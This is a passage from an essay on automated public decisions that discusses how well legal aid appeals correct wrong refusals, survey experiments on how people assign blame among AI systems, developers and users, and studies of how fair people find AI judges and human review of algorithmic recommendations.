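Whoever reconsiders the refusal should redo the calculation from the form before seeing the software's answer. The appeal also needs to be decided before the custody hearing. If the parent loses custody in May and wins her legal aid appeal in June, the lawyer comes too late to represent her at the hearing. A court that knows about a pending legal aid appeal should therefore be reluctant to go ahead without her lawyer, unless the delay would harm the child.

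### Measuring whether challenges work

Public bodies often publish how many people appeal and how many win, but these figures are hard to interpret. For years, British tribunals have overturned well over half of the decisions they heard refusing Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. That could mean the original decisions were poor, or that mainly people with strong cases persisted. A low success rate could mean that the decisions were good, or that people cannot win an appeal without a lawyer.

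Two legal aid boards could have the same appeal figures but treat people very differently. Suppose each board refuses 10,000 people, 1,500 of them wrongly, and 400 appeal and 60 win. Board A corrects only those 60 files, while Board B notices that all 60 involved a child and searches its records for similar cases.

| | Board A | Board B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appeals | 400 | 400 |
| Successful appeals | 60 (15%) | 60 (15%) |
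| Wrong refusals corrected | 60 of 1,500 (4%) | 1,500 of 1,500 (100%) |

The important measure is the share of wrong decisions that somebody eventually corrects. To estimate it, an independent checker would need to recalculate a random sample of the refusals that nobody challenged. At Board A, a sample of 400 would contain about 60 errors, so the board could not claim that people who didn't challenge their refusals had no grounds to do so. The board would also need to record how long each correction took and whether it came before the person's court date.

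A board could cheaply test whether more detailed letters help people find errors. For three months, it would randomly assign half of the people it refused to get the usual letter and the other half to get a letter with the full calculation. An independent checker would recalculate all of these refusals, and the board would correct any errors at the end, so nobody would lose out permanently by getting the usual letter. If the full calculation led many more wrongly refused people to appeal, but few more rightly refused people, it would be helping people find real errors. If appeals rose equally among the wrongly and rightly refused, the letter would only be encouraging people to appeal, whether or not the decision was wrong. If hardly anyone appealed whichever letter they got, the board should pay for regular audits instead of relying on applicants to find its mistakes.

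## Whom do people blame when an automated decision goes wrong?

Someone who discovers a wrong decision usually has an opinion about whose fault it is, which may not match who is legally responsible. If only the caseworker is legally responsible but the public blames the legal aid board, disciplining the caseworker will look like a cover-up. This loss of trust matters because people obey the law partly out of a belief that its procedures are fair, as Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia explain in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022).

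The public may blame people who don't deserve it. English juries convicted subpostmasters who had done nothing wrong. So experiments on blame can show which rules people are likely to accept, but not which rules are right.

### Hiring, hospitals and three targets for blame

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three online experiments with 1,153 people in the United States. In the first, 209 people read about a technology firm whose AI system rejected a job applicant called Taylor. In the other two, with 406 and 538 people, a hospital's AI system decided that Taylor's symptoms were not urgent. After eight hours in the waiting room, Taylor either died or saw a doctor and got some medication.

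Participants rated how much blame the system, its developer and its user deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. Some read that the system gave an ordinary reason for its decision, some that it gave a discriminatory reason (such as "because Taylor is a woman"), and some that it gave no reason.

An ordinary explanation made no difference to whom people blamed. A discriminatory explanation increased blame for the developer most and for the user somewhat less. Taylor's death mainly increased blame for the user. Neither the discriminatory explanation nor the death had much effect on blame for the AI system, which depended far more on whether participants thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. Lima and colleagues sorted participants' written reasons for their ratings of the AI into four types, which could overlap, and estimated how each type was associated with the ratings.

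| What the participant wrote | Blame for AI | Blame for developer | Blame for user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The machine decided, or is to blame | +1.8 | +0.3 | No clear change |
| Nobody can blame a machine | −1.4 | No clear change | No clear change |
| People programmed it | −1.0 | +0.5 | No clear change |
| People should oversee it, or its user is to blame | No clear change | −0.4 | +0.4 |

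These figures don't show that the beliefs caused the blame. People who have just given the machine a high rating will naturally explain that the machine is to blame, so the first row partly repeats the rating. In the third experiment, the researchers also tried to change people's beliefs by telling some of them that the system had learned its priorities without explicit rules from its developer. This had almost no effect on how much control people thought the developer had.

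In the first row, people who blamed the machine blamed its developer slightly more than others did, so a company that blames its chatbot, as Air Canada did, probably won't escape public blame by doing so.

None of the three 2023 experiments involved a court. The "user" was a firm or a hospital, so the results apply more to organizations that deploy AI than to judges. Nobody in the stories reviewed the system's decision, so participants had no caseworker to blame. In an earlier study of bail decisions, the same team found that people blamed AI and human decision-makers about equally.

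### A judge who takes bad advice

In survey experiments in 2021 and 2022, American researchers tested how people blame judges. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. Depending on the version, the judge had decided alone, followed an algorithm that recommended probation, or rejected one that recommended prison.

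Following the algorithm's advice did not protect the judge from blame. In the first two samples, which included 2,765 people in total, participants blamed the judge more, by about 9% of the scale when the judge had followed the advice and about 6% when the judge had rejected it. In a third sample of 1,423 people, neither difference was statistically significant. People also blamed the algorithm when it had given bad advice, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. Advice from a probation officer had about the same effect as advice from software.

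One possible reason is that participants thought a judge who followed the algorithm had given up the duty to decide. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because it depends on statistical assumptions that are hard to check. Participants with the most general trust in experts placed about a third more blame on a judge who rejected the advice than those with the least trust did.

Albright suspected that Kentucky's judges followed the state's bail recommendations because they expected to share the blame if a release went wrong. These experiments suggest that the public would still have blamed the judges. The judges may have believed otherwise, and a statute also backed them. The experiments tested only a wrongful release, so they don't show whom people blame when a judge jails someone needlessly.

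### Public bodies and their suppliers

Public bodies don't escape blame by using software. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) used a Dutch experiment with 2,483 people to compare reactions to discrimination by an algorithm and by a human. Participants held the public organisation equally responsible in both cases, but they held it more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself than if an outside developer had.

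If people blame public bodies less for errors in software they buy than in software they build, cautious managers have one more reason to buy. This is a bad incentive because a legal aid board, for example, controls how its staff use the software either way, but will usually find errors in bought software harder to trace. The law should hold the board equally responsible for both, even if the public blames it less for software it bought.

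Blame also depends on who appears in the story. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that when the researchers added a developer to the story, participants' ratings of the human user fell, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. Participants judged the developer about equally harshly whether it had ignored its evaluation results for profit or had never carried out any evaluations. If people react the same way to legal aid decisions, readers will blame a caseworker more when a newspaper report mentions only the caseworker than when it also mentions the supplier.

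In a lawsuit, software is usually not among the parties who can be assigned fault, because nobody can sue it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) compares how mock jurors divide fault before and after the AI is removed as an option. The concern is "blame leakage", in which the AI's share of the fault shifts to someone else.

Who takes on a chatbot's share of the blame can determine whether a customer recovers any money. Suppose a customer in an American case lost $10,000 because of a missed deadline, and jurors think that a legal chatbot deserves 40% of the blame, the company that runs it 30%, and the customer who trusted it 30%. If the chatbot's share goes to the company, the customer recovers $7,000. If it goes to the customer, the customer bears 70% of the fault and recovers nothing in the many states that bar claims by people who are mostly at fault. A judge could reduce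 this risk by telling jurors that the company's share includes whatever its software did.

Earlier research cited in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. That fits Calabresi's argument that whoever can avoid errors most cheaply should bear their cost, though people may simply assume that developers have more money.

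### Do people think an AI judge is fair?

A procedure can seem unfair even when nobody has made a mistake. Chen and colleagues ran two experiments in 2020 and 2021 on how Americans would see an AI judge. Each participant read one story in which a ruling went against a man. In the first experiment, with 1,710 people, an arbitrator refused him a refund for a $2,500 camera, a judge denied him bail on a drugs charge, or a judge gave him the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story.

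The stories differed in whether the decision-maker was a human or an algorithm, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision was easy or hard to understand. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. When John had a hearing with the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. The decisions that were easy to understand followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor had mattered.

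Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. In the second experiment, those who read about the algorithm gave ratings 0.58 points lower on average than those who read about the human judge. This gap is modest. By a rough calculation, a randomly chosen person from the human-judge group would give a higher rating than one from the algorithm group about six times in ten. RAND's *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* also found evidence of an "algorithmic penalty" in a survey experiment about employment and unemployment decisions.

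A hearing and an understandable decision each improved the ratings by about 0.3 points overall. These are the average ratings implied by the published estimates for the second experiment:

| | Human judge | AI judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| Decision hard to understand | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| Decision easy to understand | 4.94 | 4.32 |

A hearing raised the AI judge's score too, so people evidently saw some point in speaking to a machine. An AI judge that offered both a hearing and an understandable decision scored about as well as a human judge who offered neither. This comparison favors the AI, though, because human judges can also hold hearings and explain their decisions, and when they do both, they score higher than the AI.

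Chen and colleagues also looked for the reasons behind the gap. Doubts about the AI's accuracy accounted for about 29% of it and doubts about the AI's thoroughness for 27%. The belief that the AI didn't understand John's perspective accounted for 12%, and the belief that he had less of a voice for only 2%. If that is right, people might come to accept AI judges that prove more accurate than human ones. But these percentages depend on the strong assumption that nothing else about the participants influenced both their beliefs and their fairness ratings. The researchers adjusted for trust in legal authorities but could not rule out other such influences.

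The story affected the scores more than the type of judge did. In the first experiment, the human arbitrator who refused the camera refund scored about 3.6, while the AI judge that gave a bank robber the maximum sentence scored about 4.4. Participants probably sympathised with the man who was refused the refund and thought the robber deserved his sentence. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes another study in which fairness ratings depended more on whether the outcome was favourable than on how the system explained it. People who call a procedure unfair may be objecting partly to its outcome.

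### A human signature or a chance to speak

Hardly any court lets an algorithm decide alone, so it is more useful to know what people think of a human judge who uses one. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on this question with 7,651 participants. The experiments compared sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation.

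Adding the human reviewer eliminated the fairness gap. In a talk about the experiments, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), Hermstrüwer explained that some participants read about a thorough review and others about a brief one, and that even the brief review was enough. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people rated joint decisions by humans and AI similarly to decisions by humans alone.

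The human reviewer closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Black participants also rated the procedure with a human reviewer as less fair than white participants did. An average can therefore hide distrust among people who may have good reasons for it. Virginia's judges, for example, were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores.

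Human oversight seems to improve perceived fairness more than a chance to speak does. A hearing closed less than half of the gap in perceived fairness between an AI judge and a human judge who gave no hearing, whereas a human reviewer closed all of it. This comparison is rough because the two results come from different groups of experiments. Neither group tested an appeal, which differs from a hearing because it comes after the decision.

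It would be a mistake to choose safeguards by the ranking, even if it is right. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal reviewer makes a bad system look legitimate. The caseworker with four minutes per file is such a reviewer. Most people might find the legal aid procedure fair because a human confirmed the refusal, but the parent still has no lawyer. A five-minute phone call would give her a chance to say that she has a child, though it would do less for the board's reputation.

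### From John Smith to real litigants

All these experiments asked people about somebody else's case. Participants who read about John Smith lost nothing themselves when he lost, and the story stated plainly who or what had made the decision. Real litigants often don't know that software was involved, but they know facts about their own lives that participants couldn't know about John's.

Online samples have problems too. In the experiments on the judge and the drunk driver, 38% of one sample and 60% of another failed the attention checks, and the researchers excluded them. About a fifth of Chen's participants in 2020 and 2021 could not correctly recall whether John had a hearing, which probably made the effect of a hearing look smaller than it was. Chen's participants also answered before ChatGPT existed, so few of them can have had a long conversation with an AI system.

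More experience might not change their minds, though. Researchers followed more than 1,500 workers who had received tasks from either a human manager or an "AI boss", according to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public on use* (2026). Weeks later, the experience had barely changed the workers' views on AI in government decisions, but factual information could change such views significantly. Taking orders from software is very different from losing a court case because of it. The effect of information also suggests that a story's wording matters, including the assurance that John's algorithm was highly accurate.

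A small claims court where software drafted decisions and a judge reviewed every one could help researchers learn more about whom real litigants blame. With the parties' agreement, the court could randomly give half the cases a 15-minute hearing and decide the rest on paper. It could also tell half the parties how many minutes the judge had spent on the review. Researchers would then ask winners and losers whom they held responsible for the decision.

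Chen and his co-authors worry that people will be less willing to obey judges they consider unfair, but their experiments measured only opinions. Researchers could also record what people do, such as whether the losing side in a small claims court pays within 30 days. If 60% normally paid, researchers would need about 1,500 losing parties in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 55%.

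A second judge who has not seen the software's draft should also re-decide a random sample of the cases. If people accepted wrong decisions as readily as right ones, the court could not treat a lack of complaints as a sign that its reviews were working.
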